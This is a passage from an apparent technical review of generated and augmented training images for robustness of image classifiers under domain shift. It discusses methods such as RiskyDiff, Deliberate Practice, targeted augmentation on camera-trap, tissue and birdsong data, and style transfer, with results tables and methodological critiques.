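Dream-ID's lead also depends on the variance σ², which controls how far the new pictures depart from their starting points. Dream-ID did best at σ² = 0.01. At 0.005, 0.02 and 0.03, its accuracy was between 77.7% and 78.5% on ImageNetV2, below that of the generic prompt, and between 10.9% and 11.4% on ImageNet-A, about the same as RandAugment's. If Du and colleagues chose σ² because of these results, the main comparison is biased in Dream-ID's favour.

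The doctoral thesis *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) repeats the same results for the added pictures, so it isn't independent evidence. None of these methods selects for difficulty. Testing the effect of doing so would require two equally large sets of pictures from the same generator, one chosen at random and the other for difficulty.

### Retraining on pictures that fool the classifier

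Yu and colleagues come close to such a test with RiskyDiff, which guides a generator towards images that the classifier misclassifies. They retrained four networks on CIFAR-100, PACS and NICO++, but not on ImageNet. Each method added 120 images per class, which is 12,000 for CIFAR-100, 840 for PACS and 7,200 for NICO++.

One comparison group used the same generator, Stable unCLIP, without any guidance towards difficulty. Two others used AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser, earlier methods that look for difficult pictures with fewer safeguards for the label. On PACS, the networks trained on paintings and faced photographs, cartoons and sketches. On NICO++, they trained on four settings and faced two others. Averaged over the four networks, the results were:

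| Added pictures | CIFAR-100 | PACS, unseen domains | NICO++, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| Unguided | 78.9% | 75.0% | 71.7% |
| AdvDiff | 78.3% | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| AdvDiffuser | 78.3% | 75.5% | 71.7% |
| RiskyDiff | 79.4% | 80.3% | 74.0% |

RiskyDiff beat the unguided pictures by 5.3 points on PACS and 2.3 on NICO++, which is some of the best evidence that difficult generated pictures can help with domain shift. On PACS, its lead was larger for networks that misclassified more of its pictures. The lead was 4.2 points for DenseNet-121, which misclassified 19% of them, and 7.0 for ResNet-50, which misclassified 57%. The other two networks fell in between in the same order, but four networks are too few to establish a trend.

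RiskyDiff differs from the unguided group in its fitted image embeddings and class-name term as well as in difficulty, so these could also contribute to its results. Repeating the method with only the loss guidance removed, then retraining on the generated images, would show how much the guidance contributes. Yu and colleagues tested the method with parts removed, but they measured how many images fooled the classifier, not how well it performed after retraining.

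AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser also try to generate difficult images, but they helped very little. Yu and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels, which is plausible because some of the images generated as cats look more like tigers. The two methods also use a different kind of conditioning, so their results don't isolate the effect of the wrong labels.

### Curating a pool of generated pictures

It is also possible to generate a large pool of pictures first and then choose among them. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, found that generators produce too many typical pictures of each class and too few unusual ones. Their selection method has three steps:

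1. For each real photograph, find the most similar photograph of the same class. Photographs that are the nearest neighbour of at least one other form the typical group, and the rest form the unusual group.
2. Compare each generated picture with the photographs in both groups. Its score is $(1-\alpha)$ times its similarity to a real photograph plus α times a measure of how far it departs from the typical pattern.
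3. Select the highest-scoring pictures for each group.

They set α to 0.5 in the main experiments. All selection methods drew on the same pool and could keep the same number of pictures. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary validation pictures for networks trained from scratch on real photographs plus one or three million generated pictures:

| Selection from the pool | ViT-B/16, 1 million | ViT-B/16, 3 million | ResNet-50, 1 million | ResNet-50, 3 million |
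|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.9% | 73.5% | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| Highest CLIP score | 69.2% | 70.9% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| Curated | 71.5% | 74.0% | 72.1% | 73.3% |

Without generated pictures, ViT-B/16 scored 64.2% and ResNet-50 scored 69.3%. Adding a million random generated pictures improved ViT-B/16 by 6.7 points, and curating them added another 0.6. Liu and colleagues report that curated pictures also gave the best results on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C.

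This experiment includes the random comparison group needed to test selection, but it selects for similarity and variety, not difficulty. Variety and difficulty may overlap, because classifiers made more mistakes on the unusual photographs in the CIFAR-10 tests. Variety also seems more useful when the pool is better. The best α was close to 0 with a weaker generator, and higher with better generators and larger training sets.

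Keeping only the pictures that CLIP scored as the best matches for the class name did worse than choosing at random, and Liu and colleagues found that this filter favours typical pictures. A method that uses a strict CLIP filter to protect labels could therefore remove wrongly labelled pictures and still make the training set less useful.

### Deliberate Practice

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, generate new pictures in response to the classifier's progress. Deliberate Practice uses no real photographs for training, though it uses some to monitor accuracy:

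1. Generate an initial set of pictures from the class names and train on it.
2. When accuracy on real validation photographs stops improving, generate more pictures. At each denoising step, steer towards pictures on which the classifier's prediction has high entropy.
3. Add these to the training set and continue. Repeat until the final phase of training.

As in ME-ADA, using entropy favours pictures with uncertain predictions over those with confident but wrong ones. The kinds of pictures that are hard for the classifier also change during training. For "school bus", early rounds produced buses in unusual colours, and later rounds produced unusual shapes and viewpoints. Pictures the classifier misclassified when they were added had often been easier for an earlier version of it.

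Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared Deliberate Practice with generating all the pictures in advance without guidance. On 100 ImageNet classes, Deliberate Practice needed 400,000 pictures to match the best result unguided generation achieved with 3 million. On all 1,000 classes, it did better with 640,000 pictures than unguided generation did with 13 million. We can't attribute the whole reduction to the difficulty of the pictures, because the two methods also differ in when they generate them.

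In a smaller experiment that controls for timing, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues trained a classifier on 130,000 generated pictures for 17,000 steps and then added another 130,000. They chose the added pictures by taking those with the highest entropy from pools of different sizes, up to 2.4 million. The smallest pool held only 130,000, so they kept every picture, which amounts to random selection. Accuracy rose as selection became stricter, up to a point, and then fell. Steering the generator directly gave a similar pattern with about a fifth of the computation. This is the cleanest test described here of difficulty in generated pictures, but it measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, not under domain shift.

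Their theory also predicts that selection helps only up to a point. It studies a linear classifier on examples x drawn from a Gaussian distribution, with the correct label given by the sign of $w_0^\top x$. The selection keeps an example only if it lies close to the boundary of some other classifier $w_s$:

$$|w_s^\top x|\le\xi$$

If $w_s$ has length 1 and the Gaussian has unit variance in every direction, setting ξ to 0.5 keeps about 38% of the examples. Moderate selection lets the final classifier learn from fewer examples, but very strict selection makes the classifier worse. In this model, every label is correct, even near the boundary. Images from an image generator may not match their labels, so the best selection in practice may be less strict than the theory suggests.

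Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also tested longer runs on the robustness sets. The table compares their largest run with training on real photographs and with a larger unguided run from an earlier study:

| Training pictures | Ordinary validation | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million photographs | 82.6% | 70.9% | 32.5% | 44.6% | 29.4% |
| 64 million generated, unguided | 54.0% | 46.0% | 32.4% | 52.5% | 9.4% |
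| 9.1 million from Deliberate Practice | 55.1% | 49.3% | 36.0% | 57.2% | 13.4% |

Training with Deliberate Practice beat training on real photographs by 12.6 points on ImageNet-R, despite doing far worse on ordinary pictures. Unguided generated pictures already gave 7.9 points of that advantage, perhaps because the generator had learned from renditions on the web. The other 4.7 points could come from the difficulty of the guided pictures or from differences in training between the two studies. On 100 classes, Deliberate Practice also beat an earlier unguided run on ImageNet-R, by 76.6% to 59.4%, but did worse on ImageNetV2, at 66.3% against 72.3%. Testing the unguided version on these sets after the same training procedure would show how much the guidance contributes.

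### Results from large pretrained models

Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on about 14 million labelled pictures reduced ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures helped more, but Instagram contains renditions, so the model may have seen some during pretraining.

Models trained on captioned web images have since done far better than any of the augmented networks above. In 2021, the largest version of CLIP scored about 89% on ImageNet-R and 77% on ImageNet-A without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Google's CoCa, a larger model trained on both captions and labelled pictures, reached 96.5% and 90.2% in 2022. By comparison, ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 46.8% on ImageNet-R. CoCa scored lower on the other two sets, with 77.6% on ImageNet-Sketch and 80.7% on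 ImageNetV2.

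## Shifts between cameras, hospitals and cities

Some of what changes between real places helps to identify what is in an image, unlike the change in style between a photograph of a giraffe and a sketch of one. Koh and colleagues describe how ecologists train a classifier on photographs from existing camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, and then use it on photographs from new ones. Each new camera has a new background, most of which the classifier should ignore. But the background also shows whether the camera is in savanna or forest, which narrows down the animals likely to walk past.

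### What to randomise and what to keep

In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) sort image features by whether they vary between domains and whether they help predict the class across all possible domains.

| | Similar in every domain | Varies between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the class | The animal itself | Habitat, such as savanna or forest |
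| Doesn't predict the class | The direction the animal faces | The exact arrangement of trees and rocks |

The same division applies to tissue slides. Stain colour and cancer stage both vary between hospitals. Stain colour is incidental, but cancer stage affects how tumours look, so a classifier needs to recognise those differences.

Augmentations differ in which features they randomise. Generic augmentation, such as a horizontal flip, mostly changes features that were already similar in every domain. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies between domains, including the habitat, whereas domain-targeted augmentation randomises the trees and rocks but keeps the habitat.

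### A model with too few cameras

Gao and colleagues study this choice in a linear model. Each domain d has useful attributes and incidental ones, drawn independently from Gaussian distributions with variance τ². Pictures show these attributes with some noise:

$$x_{\text{robust}}\mid d \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu^{(d)}_{\text{robust}},\sigma^2 I),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\mid d \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu^{(d)}_{\text{spu}},\sigma^2 I)$$

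The model predicts a number y instead of a class. This number depends on the object and on the useful attributes:

$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}}^\top x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{robust}}^\top \mu^{(d)}_{\text{robust}} + \text{noise}$$

The training set has unlimited pictures from each of D domains, but D is small, so an incidental attribute can match a useful one by coincidence. More pictures from the same cameras will never reveal the coincidence.

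For example, suppose there are two training cameras. One stands in savanna with a rock in view, and the other in forest without a rock. Savanna and "rock" both have the value 1, and forest and "no rock" the value −1. The number to predict is the habitat value, and σ² is 0.1. Leaving out the object features, least squares gives the weights

$$\hat\theta = (\sigma^2 I + M)^{-1}M\beta,\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \beta=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

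where M averages the products of the cameras' attributes. The result is 0.476 for both the habitat and the rock. The table shows what happens at two new savanna cameras, where the right answer is 1:

| Augmentation | Weight on habitat | Weight on rock | Prediction with a rock | Prediction without a rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or generic | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Domain-targeted | 0.909 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
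| Domain-invariant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Randomising the rock makes it useless during training, so the model relies on the habitat. Randomising both the rock and the habitat leaves the model with no useful feature. A third training camera, in savanna without a rock, would also break the coincidence between rock and habitat, and the weights would then be 0.90 and 0.03 without any augmentation. But real backgrounds have far more incidental features than one rock, and each new camera rules out only some of the coincidences.

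The theory doesn't cover worst-case augmentation, but the example shows a problem with it. The unaugmented model gives the habitat and the rock equal weight, so changing either one affects the loss equally fast. Searching for high loss therefore doesn't reveal which one is safe to change. If the search changes the habitat and keeps the original label, the model learns to ignore the habitat, as it does with domain-invariant augmentation.

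For the general case, let $p_{\text{dom}}$ be the number of attributes that vary between domains, $p_{\text{robust}}$ the number of useful ones, and γ² = τ²/σ². The excess error is the average squared error on new domains beyond that of the best possible linear model. With

$$C = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

the theorems state:

- Without augmentation, the excess error is at least $C(1-D/p_{\text{dom}})$ when D is below $p_{\text{dom}}$. Generic augmentation has the same lower bound.
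- With domain-invariant augmentation, it is exactly C, however many domains there are.
- With domain-targeted augmentation, it shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log D/D$ once D is large enough compared with $p_{\text{robust}}$.

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues use 5 useful attributes and 500 incidental ones, with τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.1. If $\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2$ is 1 and there are 243 domains, the excess error is at least 0.47 without augmentation, 0.91 with domain-invariant augmentation and at most 0.03 with domain-targeted augmentation.

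The result for generic augmentation assumes unlimited pictures. In a simulation with only 5,000 examples, generic augmentation did reduce the error, because it stopped the model from memorising examples. Domain-invariant augmentation also beat ordinary training in that simulation when there were few domains, but did worse than ordinary training as the number of domains grew. Neither kind of augmentation solves the problem of having too few domains.

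The theory also assumes that the training and target domains come from the same population. That assumption is reasonable for a new camera in a network of hundreds, but not for a move from photographs to sketches, because the population that supplied the training domains may contain nothing like sketches.

### Trials on wildlife, tissue and birdsong

Gao and colleagues then tested the idea on three datasets. iWildCam, from WILDS, has 182 classes and photographs from 243 training cameras. Their augmentation for it works as follows:

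1. Cut the animal out of its photograph, using a mask that marks its outline.
2. Find the training cameras that have photographed the same species.
3. Paste the animal onto a random empty photograph from one of those cameras.

The third step has plenty to choose from, since 48,021 of the 129,809 training photographs contain no animal.

Camelyon17, also from WILDS, asks whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. It has three training hospitals. Here the augmentation slightly changes the apparent amounts of dye in the tissue. Dyes absorb light, so taking the logarithm of the pixel values x and multiplying by the inverse of a matrix M, which holds the colours of the dyes, gives an estimate of the amounts:

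$$S=-\log(x+\epsilon)\,M^{-1},\qquad x'=\exp\!\big[-(\alpha S+\beta)M\big]-\epsilon$$

The augmentation draws α at random between 1 − s and 1 + s, and β between −s and s. The small constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If s is 0.1, a dye amount of 0.50 can become any value between 0.35 and 0.65.

The team assembled BirdCalls, which contains five-second recordings of 31 bird species. A classifier takes each recording as a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time. The augmentation pastes a bird's call onto a bird-free recording from the same region, then varies the spectrogram's colours to imitate different microphone settings.

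The table shows results on unseen cameras, hospitals and microphones. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species, then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Training | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy | BirdCalls, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2% | 65.2% | 27.8% |
| RandAugment | 33.3% | 75.3% | – |
| MixUp, which blends two examples | 28.9% | 69.4% | 26.3% |
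| CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another | 28.4% | 60.9% | – |
| SpecAugment, which blanks out strips of a spectrogram | – | – | 22.8% |
| Random high-pass or low-pass filters | – | – | 31.8% |
| Domain-targeted | 36.5% | 90.5% | 37.8% |

RandAugment achieved about half of the gain from domain-targeted augmentation on iWildCam and 40% of it on Camelyon17, although it uses no knowledge of cameras or hospitals. SpecAugment, a generic method for audio, lowered the score on new microphones by five points, even though it raised the score on familiar ones from 70.0% to 71.4%. The standard errors are at most 0.5 points on iWildCam, 2.6 on Camelyon17 and 1.2 on BirdCalls, so the domain-targeted methods lead by much more than the standard errors.

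All the winning augmentations are random, and the dye changes are quite small. The trials show how much the choice of what to vary can matter when selection is random. They include no worst-case augmentation, so they don't test whether random selection beats a worst-case search.

A second test removed the rule about plausible backgrounds. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera scored 34.7% on iWildCam, and pasting bird calls onto recordings from any region scored 33.7% on BirdCalls. Keeping the habitat added 1.8 and 4.1 points, which supports the theory's recommendation. But the unrestricted version still beat ordinary training by 4.5 and 5.9 points, and beat RandAugment on iWildCam. Most of the gain therefore came from varying the background, even without matching the habitat. One reason may be that the animal or call alone is usually enough to identify the species, whereas in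 the small example above, only the habitat was informative.

Copy-paste requires more information than stain jitter. It needs the animals' outlines, which came from separate detection and segmentation models, and a record of which camera took each photograph. It would add little variety with only one source domain. Stain jitter needs only the colours of the dyes, so a laboratory could use it with slides from a single hospital.

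The benefit was smaller for a stronger model. When Gao and colleagues further trained a large version of CLIP, stain jitter raised its accuracy on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1%, and copy-paste raised its score on iWildCam from 43.5% to 45.5%. Even without augmentation, CLIP did better on both datasets than the smaller networks with augmentation.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced LISA, which chooses examples to blend by their class and domain rather than their loss. On Camelyon17, LISA blended images with the same label and scored 77.1%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. The paper also tested GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the training hospitals with the highest loss. This form of worst-case training didn't help, scoring 68.4%. Like other reweighting methods, GroupDRO can't produce a new stain.

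These results varied by six to seven points between runs. The averages also differ between papers. In the trial by Gao and colleagues, ordinary training scored 65.2% and LISA scored 73.6%. Differences of a few points on Camelyon17 are therefore weak evidence, but stain jitter's 15-point lead over RandAugment is too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Testing RandAugment one operation at a time

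Generic augmentation can partly overlap with what varies between domains. Wiles and colleagues examined this in a comparison of 19 methods on six datasets, for which they trained more than 85,000 models. They tested each RandAugment operation separately, randomly choosing for each image whether to apply the operation or leave the image unchanged.

No operation gave a strong improvement on every dataset. Inverting the colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D, two synthetic datasets where the target domain has unseen colours. It hurt performance on iWildCam, smallNORB (where the viewing angle changes) and MPI3D. The MPI3D result is surprising because that dataset also has unseen colours in its target domain. Whether inversion helps may therefore also depend on how the colours change.

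RandAugment's saturation operation helped on most datasets but hurt on Camelyon17, even though stain jitter was successful. A plausible explanation is that changing how much dye a slide contains closely imitates the differences between hospitals, while changing its saturation does not. This is not proven, because the two papers also used different networks and training settings.

These results also help explain why RandAugment's scores are so inconsistent. It draws both useful and harmful operations at random, and the share of each depends on the dataset. On Camelyon17, the full set of operations still helped in the trial by Gao and colleagues, even though it includes one that Wiles and colleagues found harmful there.

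No method was best on every dataset in the wider comparison. When the target domain had attribute values not seen in training, pretraining on ImageNet and simple augmentation with crops, flips and colour changes were the most consistent methods. On Camelyon17, though, the best results came from augmentation or DANN, which trains a network to produce features that don't reveal which hospital an image came from. On iWildCam, changing the type of network helped more than any augmentation. Hand-written augmentation did poorly when training sets were small.

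CycleGAN, a generative model that learned to redraw pictures from one domain in the style of another, did best when an incidental attribute was correlated with the class in training. It helped less when the attribute took values not seen in training. This is to be expected, because a model trained to convert between known hospitals' stains has no direct example of a new hospital's stain.

None of the 19 methods uses worst-case augmentation. The closest is JTT, which trains one classifier, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Like GroupDRO, it only reweights existing pictures, and it didn't consistently beat ordinary training.

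### Painting styles for street scenes

Driving datasets involve a larger change in appearance. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) trained networks on street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and tested them on real photographs from BDD100K, Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas. The networks had to label every pixel as one of 19 classes, such as road or person. The score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the classes.

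They redrew the game images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. The method computes features for both pictures and gives the street scene's features the average and spread of the painting's:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

Here c is the features of the street scene, s is the features of the painting, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each channel. A second network turns the result back into a picture. The layout of the street mostly stays the same, so the original labels still apply.

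Earlier studies used as few as 8 or 15 styles. With ResNet-18, 15 styles did better than no augmentation, but only about as well as random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Using 10,000 styles helped much more than redrawing each image three times with the same 15. Average scores were almost the same for paintings with low, medium and high texture complexity (32.1%, 32.2% and 32.2%).

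Styles taken from random paintings even worked better than styles taken from the real target photographs. This is evidence against the simple view of coverage that augmented images should always look as much like the target domain as possible. Eisenhardt and colleagues attribute the result to the greater variety of the paintings. Real street photographs resemble one another, so a network trained on their styles may still be able to rely on colour and texture. Training on the styles of thousands of paintings makes those cues unreliable, so the network does better to rely on layout.

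Their full recipe combines 10,000 styles, several versions of each image, some unaltered images and random colour changes. They compared it with colour changes alone on two types of network:

| Training | ResNet-50, average mIoU | DeiT-S16, a transformer, average mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | 31.5% | 35.1% |
| Random colour changes | 37.9% | 36.5% |
| Full recipe | 40.7% | 40.0% |

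Simple colour changes brought 70% of the total gain on ResNet-50 but only 27% on the transformer, where they lowered the score on two of the three target sets. Transformers tend to rely less on texture, which may be why colour changes helped less. An augmentation's value therefore depends on the network's weaknesses as well as the target domain.

Style transfer can also damage labels by blurring small objects or removing the textures that distinguish one class from another. In a separate ResNet-50 experiment, the recipe raised the score for roads from 44.6% to 80.2%, but the score for trains, a rare class, fell from 3.5% to 2.8%. The study supports wide random variation, but it has no RandAugment or worst-case group, so it does not show whether searching for hard styles would do better.

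### Generated pictures of wildlife

Generative models can add changes of place and lighting that hand-written operations can't. Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, tested such a method, called ALIA, on camera-trap photographs. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested generated medical images. Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, returned to camera traps and added a worst-case search. The trials differ in what they compare:

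| Trial | Pictures | RandAugment included | Worst-case augmentation included | Unlabelled target pictures used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunlap and colleagues | Camera traps | Yes | No | Accounts differ |
| Ktena and colleagues | Tissue slides | No, other colour changes | No | No |
| Ktena and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Yes | No | No |
| Ktena and colleagues | Skin photographs | Yes | No | Yes |
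| Yeo and colleagues | Camera traps | Yes | Yes | In the guided version |

ALIA describes a dataset's settings in words and uses those descriptions to edit its photographs with a diffusion model. For camera-trap photographs, a prompt might describe an animal near a large body of water. Dunlap and colleagues then use CLIP to remove obvious failures, and also remove edits that a classifier trained on the original photographs classifies with very high confidence.

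According to the ALIA paper, the descriptions come from domains in the training data, but Yeo and colleagues say ALIA captions examples from the test distribution. This matters because captions of test photographs would reveal what images from the unseen cameras look like.

ALIA originally outperformed RandAugment, CutMix, plain text-to-image generation and even adding more real photographs on the camera-trap dataset iWildCam, according to *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024). Dunlap and colleagues later announced that they were rerunning their experiments because of a bug in how they saved their models. In the corrected results, traditional augmentation outperformed ALIA on a dataset of bird species. The original iWildCam result is therefore weak evidence until corrected figures confirm it.

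Yeo and colleagues used a smaller version of iWildCam with seven classes, 6,000 training photographs and two unseen camera locations. They kept each animal's pixels fixed and let Stable Diffusion redraw the rest. Their search changes the prompt's embedding c instead of the picture:

$$\max_c\;\mathbb{E}_y\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim g(y,c)}\big[\ell(f(\tilde x),y)\big]$$

Here g(y, c) generates pictures with label y from prompt c. Each prompt applies to many animals, so the search is for settings that are hard in general, such as a snowy background, rather than a separate change to each photograph.

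Keeping the animal's pixels didn't fully protect the label, because the search learned to add a second animal, such as an elephant beside a giraffe. Yeo and colleagues therefore changed the objective to reward uncertain predictions, much as ME-ADA's entropy term does. This discourages adding an obvious elephant, which would make the classifier confident.

They also made a guided version, which pulls the generated pictures towards the target domain using 64 daytime and 64 night-time unlabelled photographs from each of the two test locations. Because it uses photographs from the target domain, this version is a form of domain adaptation.

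With only a few added pictures, the unguided search did better than ALIA's prompts and about as well as the guided version. With more pictures, the guided version did best. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 84.0%, compared with 72.9% for pictures from a plain camera-trap prompt. That 11-point gain reflects both selection for difficulty and information about the target, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

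The usefulness of the pictures depended partly on which classifier guided their generation. A vision transformer scored 77.2% with pictures made using its own feedback, but 72.6% with pictures made for ResNet-50, slightly below the 73.1% it scored with pictures from the plain prompt. ResNet-50 did equally well with either set. Two networks are too few to establish a rule, but the transformer's result suggests that pictures made to be difficult for one model may be of little use to another.

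A related experiment on indoor scenes comes closer to isolating selection. The task was to estimate how far away each point in a picture is. Yeo and colleagues generated pictures from random prompt embeddings and from embeddings they had searched for high loss, using the same generator. The table shows the average error of a U-Net, a standard network for such tasks, where lower is better:

| Added pictures | Common corruptions | Corruptions that follow the 3D scene | Another dataset of rooms |
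|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.93 | 4.79 | 5.38 |
| Random prompts | 4.96 | 4.11 | 5.14 |
| High-loss prompts | 4.36 | 4.02 | 5.12 |

Searching for difficult prompts made a clear difference on common corruptions, where random prompts didn't help at all. It added little on the 3D corruptions and almost nothing on the other dataset, whose shift is most like a change of place. There, nearly all of the gain came from more varied images. Repeating the search for eight rounds as the network learned gave about the same error as one round.

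### Generated medical images

Ktena and colleagues trained diffusion models on medical images, generated new images with chosen diagnoses, and mixed them with the real training images. On Camelyon17, they trained the generator on images from the three training hospitals, including 1.8 million unlabelled ones. Simple colour augmentation still helped. The best method added random colour changes to the generated images and raised accuracy at the test hospital by 7.7 points over no augmentation.

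For chest X-rays, a classifier was trained on one public collection and tested on another with different patients and equipment. Generated images raised the average AUC over five conditions by 5.2%. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it. RandAugment was one of the methods used for comparison.

For skin conditions, the training photographs came from the United States, and the harder of two test sets came from Australia. RandAugment alone improved the detection of high-risk conditions on familiar data but not on the Australian photographs. In the setting with the least balanced training data, generated images improved sensitivity to high-risk conditions by 63.5% on the Australian set. But the generator was trained on unlabelled photographs from both test populations, which RandAugment did not use, so the comparison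 doesn't show that a generator beats RandAugment when both use the same data.

Dermatologists who checked some of the generated skin images considered only half of them good enough for a diagnosis. For the usable images, their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, similar to the 54% agreement on real photographs. These images therefore seem to show their conditions about as well as real ones do, but agreement this low leaves a lot of uncertainty about individual labels.

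Ktena and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are especially typical examples of a disease. Their training set had fewer than 50 images of melanoma, and experts were highly confident about only five. The generator could supply many more clear examples. Worst-case augmentation would do almost the opposite and look for melanomas that the classifier mistakes for something else. When a class has very few good examples, adding typical ones may help more than adding hard ones.

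*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) instead attributes the success of this approach to outside data that contains real information about the target population. This explanation fits the skin experiment well but the X-ray experiment less well, because the X-ray generator used no images from the target collection and the classifier still improved.

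## Outside data, compute and tuning as rival explanations

As in the skin experiment, outside data could explain the gains from any pretrained generator. Stable Diffusion was trained on web images that include drawings, paintings and clip art, so better accuracy on sketches could come from those images, whether the method chose its generated pictures at random or for their difficulty.

### Retrieving pictures instead of generating them

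To test for this, researchers can replace the generated pictures with the same number of real ones, retrieved from the generator's own training data by matching each class name, and train in the same way. If the retrieved pictures do at least as well, the generator has added nothing useful beyond access to its training data.

Burg, Wenzel and colleagues published *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation* in 2023, and Geng, Hsieh and colleagues published *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images: Using Retrieved Real Images Performs Better* in 2024. In November 2026, Kua and Song's *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* summarized both papers as showing that retrieved images match or beat generated ones on natural-image benchmarks. They mention no rebuttal.

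The control would be just as useful on natural-image benchmarks, even though they don't test a move from photographs to sketches. In the Deliberate Practice trial, for example, training on unguided generated pictures beat training on real ImageNet photographs by 7.9 points on ImageNet-R. A group trained on renditions retrieved from the web would show whether generation contributed to that gain.

A web collection used for retrieval may contain copies of the test pictures, so researchers have to remove those first. It may also lack pictures of rare combinations, such as a giraffe lying in snow, which a generator can compose from separate examples of giraffes and snow. Generation could therefore be worthwhile for rare combinations, even if retrieval is better for common ones.

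### Large gains from Stable Diffusion with few photographs

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, compared seven earlier methods in a common framework, UniDiffDA. All the methods used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and made five pictures per real photograph. In the main experiments, a ResNet-50 started from random weights and trained on small subsets of standard datasets. The table shows its accuracy on new pictures of the same kind, with the number of real training pictures per class in brackets:

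| Training | Caltech-101 (25) | CIFAR-100 (100) | ImageNet-100 (250) | ImageNet (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pictures only | 49.95% | 55.22% | 65.28% | 22.37% |
| Mixup | 51.75% | 58.06% | 67.45% | 23.54% |
| CutMix | 47.65% | 56.08% | 68.40% | 24.08% |
| Real Guidance | 67.20% | 66.69% | 76.83% | 39.07% |
| GIF | 76.11% | 68.23% | 78.63% | 39.52% |
| Diff-Mix | 75.80% | 71.37% | 78.29% | 39.93% |

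Real Guidance is SDEdit with a plain prompt. GIF adjusts the noise to make the results more varied and uses prompts such as "an oil painting of colorful dog". Diff-Mix first fine-tunes the generator on the real pictures, then puts an animal from one class into the background of another. None of these three methods searches for pictures that the current classifier gets wrong. Li and colleagues left out methods that do because the experimental designs of those methods were too different.

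The gains are far larger than those of Mixup and CutMix, but both are weak baselines. On a bird species dataset with ten photographs per class, CutMix scored 59.49%, compared with 69.94% for no augmentation. The main tables don't include RandAugment.

The training sets also differ in size. Adding five generated pictures to every real one makes the set six times as large, so each pass through it takes six times as many optimiser steps (updates of the network's parameters). On Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, training the classifier took 0.68 GPU hours with generated pictures and 0.18 without. Two other experiments in the same paper help show how much this matters:

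| Training | Caltech-101 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures only | 49.95% | 55.22% |
| Five near-copies added per picture (Real Guidance at strength 0.1) | 54.96% | 58.10% |
| GIF pictures in place of some real ones, same training length | 56.37% | 62.79% |
| GIF pictures in place of all real ones | 51.43% | 31.78% |
| GIF pictures added to the real ones | 76.11% | 68.23% |

On Caltech-101, training longer on near-copies added about 5 points, training on more varied images for the original length added about 6, and training longer on more varied images added 26. Longer training alone therefore can't explain the result, but much of the benefit of varied images seems to depend on it. RandAugment can also generate varied images for longer training, with almost no computation, so the most important comparison to add to this benchmark is a training set enlarged with RandAugment images.

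How much a generator helps also depends on what was in its training data. On a dataset of 810 plant, animal and fungus species, all four methods tested lowered accuracy, from 41.88% to between 32.91% and 38.96%. Stable Diffusion was trained on many pictures of dogs but probably can't reproduce the small differences between related beetles. When Li and colleagues grouped the same pictures into 123 taxonomic orders instead of species, the best method beat ordinary training by half a percentage point.

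### Naming the target style

One experiment in UniDiffDA does involve domain shift. The classifier trained on 20 pictures per class from DomainNet's "real" domain, and the test covered all six domains:

| Training | Real (source) | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pictures only | 24.5% | 6.4% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Real Guidance | 42.1% | 22.4% | 5.9% | 17.0% | 3.2% | 11.4% |
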